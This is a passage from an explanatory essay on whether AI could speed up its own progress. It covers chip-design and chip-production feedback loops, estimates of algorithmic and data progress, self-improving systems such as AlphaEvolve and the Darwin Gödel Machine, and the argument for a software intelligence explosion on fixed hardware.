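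| | Better chips | More chips |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | research and design | mining, transport, construction and running factories |
| Main delay | months to adapt factories, then many months to print chips | years to build new factories |
| Room before physical limits | about 1,000,000-fold | about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |
| Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | about 65 percent | about 80 percent |

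Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The odds also leave out regulation, conflict and other ways people might hold the process back, so the overall chances are lower.

The estimate for better chips is based on the industry's history. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, and acceleration requires only a little more than one. But those inputs included laboratories, equipment and experiments, while AIs without robots would supply only the thinking. Forethought also expects the returns to fall as chips approach physical limits.

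A better chip design also takes time to have its full effect, because it doesn't speed up the chips a company already owns. Suppose a company owns a million chips and can get 500,000 new ones a year. If the new chips are twice as fast, the company needs a full year to double its total computing power. A software improvement that doubled efficiency would work on all million chips as soon as the company installed it.

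In the second loop, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so growth is exponential for as long as materials last. If the robots also improve their own design, the growth rate rises. Scarce materials could slow growth, although Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

Exponential growth can still be slow. If factories and robots took three years to double their number, growing 100,000-fold would take about 17 doublings, or 50 years. Forethought cites fruit flies as a sign that much faster copying is physically possible, because they can double in number, brains included, within days. It adds that a fly's brain cannot run many different programs as a chip can, so machines that make chips might need longer.

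### Factories, lithography, power and money

AI computing has grown quickly without either loop. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that effective compute grew about tenfold a year up to early 2025, doubling about every three and a half months. Part of that growth came from better algorithms rather than chips.

It is less clear whether AI could keep the supply of chips growing, let alone speed it up. In August 2026, Ord listed several obstacles to Solomonoff's scenario. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has required more and more researchers and capital. There are also practical limits on how quickly manufacturers can produce a new generation of chips, especially if it needs a new manufacturing method.

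Fabrication plants are the most obvious bottleneck, because each one takes years to build. But a better chip design doesn't always need a new plant, and according to Forethought, manufacturers can often start printing one without delay. Automating the final assembly of a plant from finished parts would also shorten the loop sooner than automating every machine that makes other machines.

Lithography is harder to speed up because ASML has to build each improved machine, and a chip maker has to install it, before it can print anything. Forethought replies that the fastest parts of the industry will benefit from AI first, and that the resulting progress will shorten the slower steps. This works only if the fast parts have enough room to improve. Forethought expects about a hundredfold gain from the current approach to chips, which is fewer than seven doublings. The remaining ten-thousandfold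 would have to come from new technologies, where the delays are likely to be longest.

Yudkowsky gave a more radical answer in his 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined chip engineers who were themselves software running on the chips they made. If they met a problem that took ten years of their own time to solve, and their chips were by then 64 times as fast as at the start, the delay would last only about eight weeks for everyone else. He said that none of this would really happen, and he also assumed that the engineers' robots and sensors sped up at the same rate. A chemical process in a real factory doesn't finish 64 times sooner just because the engineers think 64 times as fast.

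Electricity limits how many chips can run. If the number of chips doubled every year and each used as much power as before, the chips in a one-gigawatt data centre would multiply in ten years into a stock using about 1,000 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. More energy-efficient chips would ease the problem, so progress in the first loop could allow more growth in the second. Forethought's 100,000-fold limit already accounts for the energy available on Earth. Capturing all of the sun's output in space would allow a further billionfold increase.

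A growing chip industry also needs capital. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes two models by Hanson. In one, people's reluctance to save normally limits investment, but if returns become high enough, they save so much that only their total wealth limits it. In the other, machines replace skilled workers and the economy doubles in months instead of years. If that is right, capital would be scarce at first and much less scarce later. But the second model's result depends partly on the assumption that computers improve faster than other technology, which the objections about factories and lithography call into question.

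An AI could also buy better chips instead of designing them. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* argues that an AI with no expertise in hardware should do whatever it does best, perhaps software, and trade for improved hardware. The AI's hardware would then improve only as fast as the industry's chips did.

### What AI has done for chips so far

Engineers have designed chips on computers for decades, so better chips already help to produce better chips. *Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes gauging the strength of this feedback by asking how much the pace of progress would change if the engineers had different computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old computers, each doubling would take about 19 months instead of 18. With computers from ten years in the future, it might take 17. One reader replied that engineers couldn't simulate modern chips on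 such old machines. Yudkowsky thought a cluster of them would be enough, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be an exception. By contrast, if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast.

AI has since taken over a small part of the engineers' work. A chip contains large blocks called macros, many of them memory units, and their arrangement affects how long the wires are and how much power the chip uses. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published by a Google team in 2020, describes a system that learned to arrange these blocks, which Google later named AlphaChip. The paper reports that the system got faster and better as it practised on more chips, and that its layouts for modern accelerators, the kind of chip that runs AI, matched or beat those of human experts.

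Other researchers disputed how good AlphaChip was. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compares it with simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. The paper's later revision covers AlphaChip both trained from scratch and fine-tuned from the weights Google released in August 2024. On a design with 532 macros, simulated annealing produced shorter wires using a fraction of the time and computing resources.

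*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) defends AlphaChip, and its subtitle calls scepticism about AI chip design "unfounded". Defenders also note that Google has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. This shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that an older method would have done worse. The test on 532 macros is a direct comparison, although a public test design may differ from Google's own chips.

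Even if AlphaChip is as good as its defenders believe, arranging macros is only one step in making a chip. If that step took two months of a two-year cycle, a program that did it instantly would shorten the cycle to 22 months. The software companies Cadence and Synopsys also sell AI tools for chip design. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Engineers are still in charge of the cycle when they use these tools.

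AI has helped more with software research than with hardware research. In August 2026, Ord gave four examples of AI contributing to AI research: finding better training algorithms, speeding up matrix multiplication, writing code and running experiments. None of them involved designing a chip. Forethought expected this, because AI laboratories can generate the data they need to automate their own work, while much of the knowledge in hardware research passes from master to apprentice at other companies. Hardware experiments must also take place in the physical world, which makes it harder to give an AI automatic feedback on its work.

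### Chips that already exist

Hardware can also matter when nobody is improving it. A new program can run immediately on every chip its owner already has, so the effect of a software advance depends on how many chips are available.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a common argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon lead to human-level AI. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg noted that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally large gain in machine intelligence. He suggested that progress might depend on rare insights that have to come in order. If so, 10,000 people working for a year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten years.

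The timing of those insights would affect how suddenly AI arrived. Suppose that a human-level program needs a computer that costs a billion dollars. If the program is ready as soon as anyone can afford the computer, its owner can run only one copy, and further growth has to wait for more hardware. If the program takes another 20 years to write and the price of computing halves every two years, the same billion dollars will buy enough hardware to run 1,024 copies on the first day. The owner could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Sandberg calls the spare computing power a "hardware overhang" and concludes that a late breakthrough in software would have sharper effects than an early one.

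Today's language models complicate this contrast, because training one takes far more computation than running one. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, while producing a token takes roughly two. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, so the same computation could produce about 60 trillion. If training took three months, the same chips could then run about 77,000 copies at once, each writing 100 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training on it. Still, a laboratory that trained the first AI able to do research would already own enough chips to run many copies, even if the software had arrived early.

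The laboratory could add to this stock quickly by buying or renting chips that currently do other work. Factories that make other kinds of chips might also switch to AI chips if those became profitable enough. Both sources are limited, and once the laboratory had used them up, it would have to wait for new production.

More copies would not necessarily produce proportionally more research. In Jones's model, with λ at 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers get only about 126 times as much done. Solomonoff, in an afterthought to his article, argued that multiplying a single large machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific productivity by much more than n, because its parts could share ideas completely, while human scientists have to put everything into words. Today's copies mostly exchange text, as people do, so Jones's model may describe them better.

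### The three questions applied to hardware

A faster chip speeds up the search for the next one only if AIs do a substantial part of that search, and today's tools probably do too little of it. If AIs took over all the thinking, the industry's past record suggests that faster chips would speed up the search considerably, provided that thinking accounted for enough of the past progress. In the simplest case, each input gets credit for a share of the five doublings of computing per dollar in proportion to its importance. More thinking alone would then be enough for progress to accelerate if thinking accounted for more than a fifth of the total.

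The loop is slower than most software loops because it depends on manufacturing and sometimes on construction. AI could speed up both, but Forethought expects software to improve first because of these delays. Better software might then account for much of the speedup in hardware.

Sandberg (2018) found that current processing speeds are far below the physical limits. At one doubling every six months, the hundredfold gain that Forethought expects from the current approach to chips would take a little over three years, and the full millionfold gain about ten. Hardware could therefore support a long period of growth, although that growth would probably start slowly. In the most gradual of Forethought's three scenarios, AI needs software, chip design and chip production together before progress can accelerate. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only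 later.

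## What redesign has contributed

A new architecture or training method has no rated speed, as a chip does, so researchers measure its value by comparing how much computation the old and new versions need to reach the same performance. If an old network needs 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the new design has a compute-equivalent gain of five. A laboratory could then reach the same score with a fifth of the chips, or train a better model with all of them.

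Algorithmic progress is the growth of this gain over the years, the part of the growth in effective compute that does not come from chips. Researchers could measure it by training every past design at several sizes, but that would take far too much computation. Most estimates instead come from statistics on models that laboratories have published.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's average error in predicting the next token:

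L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and estimated the factors that best fit the models. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, compared with about 1.4-fold for chips whose performance doubles every two years.

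At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 comes to about 22,000-fold. The physical computation that laboratories used for training grew about a millionfold over the same years, so chips contributed more than methods did. Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000 figure because no comparison in their data showed a saving that large.

Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so they show how much capability rises with computation alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of computation rose by 1. Leading models, however, gained 0.297 units a year more than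 their extra computation could explain. To get the same improvement from computation alone, a laboratory would need to multiply it each year by

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on which model family sets the slope. It is about 4 with Llama 2 and about 20 with Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, gives the highest of the well-known estimates. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher found the first model to reach the level and the later models that reached it with less computation than any before. He used the trend across these models to estimate how fast the computation needed for each level fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold.

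The rates for single levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 a year, which shows how fragile the method is. Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computation, was the first model to reach one level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less computation, by the available estimates. Scher acknowledged that nobody had made a tenfold improvement in training methods during that week. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result, but when Scher left both out, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Taking other evidence into account, he expected a rate of about 20-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

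Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and settles on a best guess of 10-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | leading models, leaving out those trained on another model's output | about 6 | 1 to 50 |
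| Scher | catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | all training, as a judgement | about 10 | 2 to 50 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues counted only pretraining and judged models by how well they predicted text. Scher judged them by tests of mathematics, programming and similar skills, which reinforcement learning can improve a great deal. His figures also include reasoning models, which do well partly because they use more computation on each answer, and the training total does not include that computation. Developers may also have tuned later models for these tests.

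Scher measured catch-up, or reaching a level that another model has already reached. Catching up is easier because a developer can train on the leading model's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained on BERT's output, which kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with 3 percent of the training computation. A frontier AI trying to improve itself has no stronger model to copy, so a catch-up rate probably overstates how fast its designs could improve.

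The statistical estimates also share some weaknesses. Laboratories rarely publish how much computation they used, so data are scarce. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting this could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

Some gains may be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an informal essay from February 2026, discusses a guess by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that progress runs at about 4-fold a year. Suppose a company gets 60 percent of the theoretical speed out of its chips. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60. They might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic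 gain, but anyone who counted the new chips at the usual 60 percent has already included that gain in the growth of computation.

### One large change and many small ones

A rate of 10-fold a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 was a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out about six years earlier. Yet Epoch AI notes that the two designs are fairly similar. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of such gains by experiment.

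Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which a researcher removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how much worse it gets. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its activation function, its way of marking word order, its normalization (a step that keeps the numbers in the network in a steady range), its learning-rate schedule and its optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Most of these parts gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older design, the LSTM, gave a factor of 21.7, but a direct comparison of the complete modern system with an LSTM showed a gain of only 7.9.

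An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look back at any earlier token through attention. To see whether the advantage of attention depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. Suppose that the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C^(−a) for an LSTM and C^(−b) for a transformer, where C is the training computation. Apart from a constant factor, a transformer trained with C then performs as well as an LSTM trained with C^(b/a), so its gain is

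C^(b/a − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if b equals a, but it doubles with every thousandfold increase in computation if b is only 10 percent larger than a.

In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and estimated that even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

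They attributed a further 3.7 to a change in how developers divide computation between the size of a network and the amount of text it reads. Until 2022, many followed advice from OpenAI to put most of any extra computation into more weights. A DeepMind team then showed, with a model named Chinchilla, that weights and data should grow at the same rate. This correction matters little for small models. The remaining changes they counted, including splitting a network into experts as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, were together worth about 2.6 after an allowance for overlap. The total is

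352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

against the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling equally, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together for 88 percent.

Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's efficiency gain at only a factor of about 7. Their formula assumed the same gain at every scale, so any gain that grew with model size would have looked like steady yearly progress. If the transformer was 100 times as efficient as an LSTM in 2018 and 1,000 times as efficient at the scale of 2025, the apparent progress over those seven years is tenfold, or about 39 percent a year, even if nobody improved the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues project that the advantage of a modern transformer with experts over the LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year. Its advantage over a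 transformer without experts stays at a factor of 2.

These results come from small experiments, with networks of at most 29 million weights. Epoch AI objects that the main conclusion requires extrapolating the trends by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The ablations also leave out changes that make long training runs stable or long prompts practical, because neither reduces the number of operations. But the finding that ordinary refinements have little combined effect does not depend on the extrapolation. The essay from February 2026, whose author had never trained a language model, likewise estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have probably yielded less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year.

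### What a small experiment can miss

Researchers usually test a new idea on a small model first. Small tests are even more useful for a program that searches for better designs, because it may try thousands. This would work well if all gains were the same at every scale. A design that saved half the computation in a ten-minute test would then save half in a three-month run.

The transformer shows how such a search could go wrong. One design might improve on the existing one by a factor of 1.5 at every scale. Another might have a factor of only 0.8 in a test with 10¹⁷ operations, making it worse than the existing design, but its factor might double with every thousandfold increase in computation, reaching 6.4 at 10²⁶ operations. A search that ranks designs by the small test would keep the first and discard the second.

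The opposite mistake is common too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other methods rely on abilities that small models lack. Training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, but the same idea later mattered a great deal for larger models.

A careful search can test each design at several sizes and compare the trends, as Gundlach and colleagues did. This takes more computation, and a small error in a trend's slope leads to a large error in the prediction when the trend is extrapolated far. A large improvement in a small experiment is therefore good evidence about small models but much weaker evidence about frontier models. Discovering a method that works best at scale, like using it, may take a lot of computation.

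*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve an AI only if there is enough training computation to use them. Automated researchers could then greatly improve the algorithms but see little benefit until the laboratory had more computation for training.

### Gains from better data

Much of the progress these estimates attribute to algorithms may come from better training text. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two, because either could let a model learn more from each token. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that data accounted for most of the progress, citing the effort laboratories put into filtering and generating text. He granted that algorithmic changes had begun to contribute more by 2025, including new forms of attention and the Muon optimizer, which DeepSeek-V4 later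 used.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. Replacing the 2019 GPT-2 recipe with the 2025 OLMo 2 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Replacing the 2019 text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with the carefully filtered 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain. Making both changes gave a gain of about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

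The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so it probably understates the benefit of designs that help more at larger scales. Patel and Han also suspect that it overstates the benefit of filtering, because poor text wastes a small network's limited capacity but does less harm to a large one. They add that work on architecture may be valuable mainly because it keeps enormous training runs from failing, which a comparison of small models cannot show.

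The cost of matching GPT-2 gives a sense of how the sources of progress combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019, and a program called nanochat now does the same for $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a possible breakdown:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| cheaper hardware | 6 |
| better learning algorithms | 5 |
| code that uses the hardware better | 2.5 |
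| better data | 8 |
| all four together | 600 |

The factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. If they are right, redesign in the strict sense (a new architecture or training algorithm) accounts for a factor of 5.

Better data counts as learning under the definitions used here, and its gains have a different limit. Most of the text collections in Patel and Han's experiment were selections from the same crawl of the web, and the gains from choosing more carefully are limited. Whether models can write enough useful new text for themselves is an open question. But testing different selections is routine, and automated researchers could run many such experiments.

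### Proof and trial in self-redesign

People made all of these changes. The oldest precise proposal for a machine that redesigns itself is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It starts with a program for its task, a formal description of itself and its aims, and a second program that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a practical way to build one.

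Requiring proof rules out harmful rewrites, provided that the machine's description of the world is correct, but it also rules out nearly every useful one. A programmer who adds a search tool to an agent expects it to help, but cannot prove how a language model with billions of weights will use it. Recent systems instead make a change, test the result and keep what works. This is much easier than proving that a change will help, but a change can pass the test and still do harm elsewhere.

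AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on whatever program its user gives it. Its loop has five steps:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any attempted solution.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
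4. The evaluator runs the new versions and scores them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how the system avoids the narrowing that affected earlier searches. It can divide the programs into groups, or "islands", that evolve independently, and it can keep programs that differ in length or complexity as well as those with the highest scores.

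Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also made one kernel, a short program that does the basic arithmetic on a chip, 23 percent faster. This sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on, by about 1 percent. AlphaEvolve therefore helped slightly to produce its own successors, but it did not alter Gemini's weights or architecture, or the loop itself.

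Making that kernel 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by about 19 percent. If this shortened training by 1 percent, the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5 percent or so.

Supplying the evaluator is also harder than the list of steps suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians and other experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search seems easier to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open version of the idea, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

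### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the agent that does the programming, whereas AlphaEvolve improves programs it is given. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) defines self-improvement as a coding task in which an agent changes its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, and the parent studies a record of tasks it failed and rewrites part of its own scaffold to produce a new agent. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. The system adds it to the archive if it still works well enough to edit code, and discards it otherwise.

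Over 80 rounds in about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing between them. The language model stayed frozen throughout. The improved scaffold also raised the scores of other language models, so it did more than work around one model's faults.

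Two weaker versions of the system help explain where such loops level off. One had no archive and always built on its latest agent, so a bad change made every later improvement harder, and the agent made little progress. In the other, the original agent did all the rewriting, and gains came early and then tapered off. The full system, in which improved agents could also do the rewriting, did better, which suggests that better agents were somewhat better at rewriting agents.

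Even the full system left one part of itself alone. It could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

### The successors of 2026

Choosing parents by their own scores can be misleading. If one agent solves 40 percent of its problems and its descendants reach 42 percent, while another solves 35 percent and its descendants reach 50 percent, the second is the better parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Ren and colleagues describe, therefore rates an agent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This comes closer to measuring whether a change makes later changes better, which a runaway would require. But the system has to produce and test many descendants to measure it.

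According to Ren and colleagues, Live-SWE-Agent instead shortens the loop by building new tools for itself while it works on a software problem, so it does not need a separate period of evolution.

Hyperagents, a 2026 system, goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this led to gains in several kinds of task. Hyperagents still runs on a language model that somebody else trained. The same paper describes an agent that designs optimizers from scratch, including ones that learn from experience. Optimizers are a more fundamental target than file-editing tools, since a better one could in principle improve how other systems learn.

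Automated search over architectures predates all of these agents. In 2021, a Google team used evolutionary search to edit the short program that defines a transformer. The result, called Primer, matched a standard model of 1.9 billion weights with about a third of the training computation, and two simple changes produced most of the gain. That gain is good by the standards of Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, but far smaller than the one they attribute to the transformer itself. The search started from a transformer and made small edits, so it was more likely to refine that design than to replace it.

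### The ceiling of each part

Gains from optimizing the code that runs a fixed design on fixed chips have the clearest limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that engineers might speed up a hasty first version 20-fold, then find another 3-fold speedup many months later. But chips cannot do useful work more than 100 percent of the time, and storing a number takes at least one bit. Engineers can find further gains each time the chips or the design change, so this kind of work never ends.

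A scaffold can help a language model use more of its abilities, and the rise from 20 to 50 percent shows how much the first scaffold left unused. It can also supply tools and memory that the model lacks. But further rewriting does little good if the model cannot recognise a correct repair or think of a useful change to its own tools. A stronger model raises that limit, but the Darwin Gödel Machine could not produce one by editing its scaffold.

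No one knows how much new architectures could still improve AI. Almost nobody would have predicted that replacing the LSTM would bring a gain of several hundredfold, and nothing in the record rules out another change of that size. But the record suggests that such changes are rare and that refining a successful architecture afterwards brings much less.

An architecture is also the slowest part to replace, because a new one has to learn nearly all its weights from scratch, as Upstage's did. An agent can try a new editing tool within hours, but a new architecture needs weeks or months of training at full scale before it can write code or help design the next one.

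## Whether better software could compound on a fixed stock of chips

If AI systems did the research themselves, a laboratory would have far more labour for redesigning them. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered whether progress could then keep accelerating without more chips.

By "software" they mean nearly everything except the hardware, including a model's architecture and training algorithm as well as its training data, fine-tuning, prompts and scaffold. Their argument therefore covers both learning and redesign. If it succeeds, it shows that the two together could run away on fixed hardware, but not that either could do so alone.

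### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems become able to do every task in AI software research, from choosing the questions to training and testing new models.
2. The chips that trained such a system can run a very large number of copies of it.
3. When the copies make the software more efficient, the same chips can run more copies, or better ones.
4. Each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the doubling before it, which means that r is above 1.
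5. Neither experiments nor training runs hold the research back enough to cancel the gain.

If all five are true, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. This can't go on forever, because r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that this limit is between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated researchers.

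Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. At first, an AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But every gain in efficiency would improve that ratio.

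A toy model illustrates how better software could compound on a fixed stock of chips. In the model, progress consists of papers, and one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. The second doubling then takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The third takes four and a half papers, which four researchers finish in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so even an endless series of them would fit into eight months.

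If the second doubling instead takes six papers and the third takes 18, these doublings last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

The toy model leaves out crowding, which Jones's equation includes. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^(0.6 − 0.5), or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. With λ at 0.4 and the same β, each takes about 7 percent more. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a month.

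| λ | β | r | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.5 months | half a month |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 14 months | 2 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Only the process in the top row runs away, but the one in the bottom row still makes software about 500 times as efficient in its first year. An r slightly below 1 is therefore not very reassuring if progress is already fast when AI takes over.

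A starting pace of one doubling a month is near the fast end of what Eth and Davidson expected. They estimated the pace in early 2025 at about one doubling every six months, and guessed that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r from the work of human researchers, before AI does any of it. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is δ × L^λ / A^β. If this rate stays constant, L^λ must be growing as fast as A^β, and therefore

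r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focuses on the efficiency of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips. He combines one estimate of this with three estimates of training efficiency, and concludes that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, r, is about 1.07.

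He also collected earlier estimates, including one from a 2024 chess study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. The estimates for language models and computer vision come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
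| computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson also cite Epoch AI's central estimates of r, which are 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method), 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, they compare efficiency gains of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of about 4. They advise readers to be especially cautious about that figure.

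They reached their best guess by adjusting the measured values. Fine-tuning and scaffolds multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. Models also gain new abilities that aren't reflected in efficiency figures, which might double it again. These adjustments gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then roughly halved it, to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more chips and the automated ones would not. Each adjustment is larger than the distance between most of the measured values and 1, so the answer depends at least as much on judgement as on data.

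The measurements are also weak. Headcounts treat a new graduate and a leading scientist as equal, and often include sales staff. Ho and Whitfill, who produced some of the highest estimates for AI, warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. They would like laboratories to run experiments instead.

### When researchers have to wait for chips

The main objection to the argument is that AI research needs computation as well as thought. Researchers have to train models to find out whether a new training method works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computation in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models it released. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

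Economists describe this with a formula for combining two inputs. Let L be the amount of research labour and E the computation available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. With equal weights, research output is

F = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. At 1, they are perfect substitutes. Below 0, they are poor substitutes, and a shortage of either limits the total. If ρ is −1, the formula becomes

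F = 2 / (1/E + 1/L)

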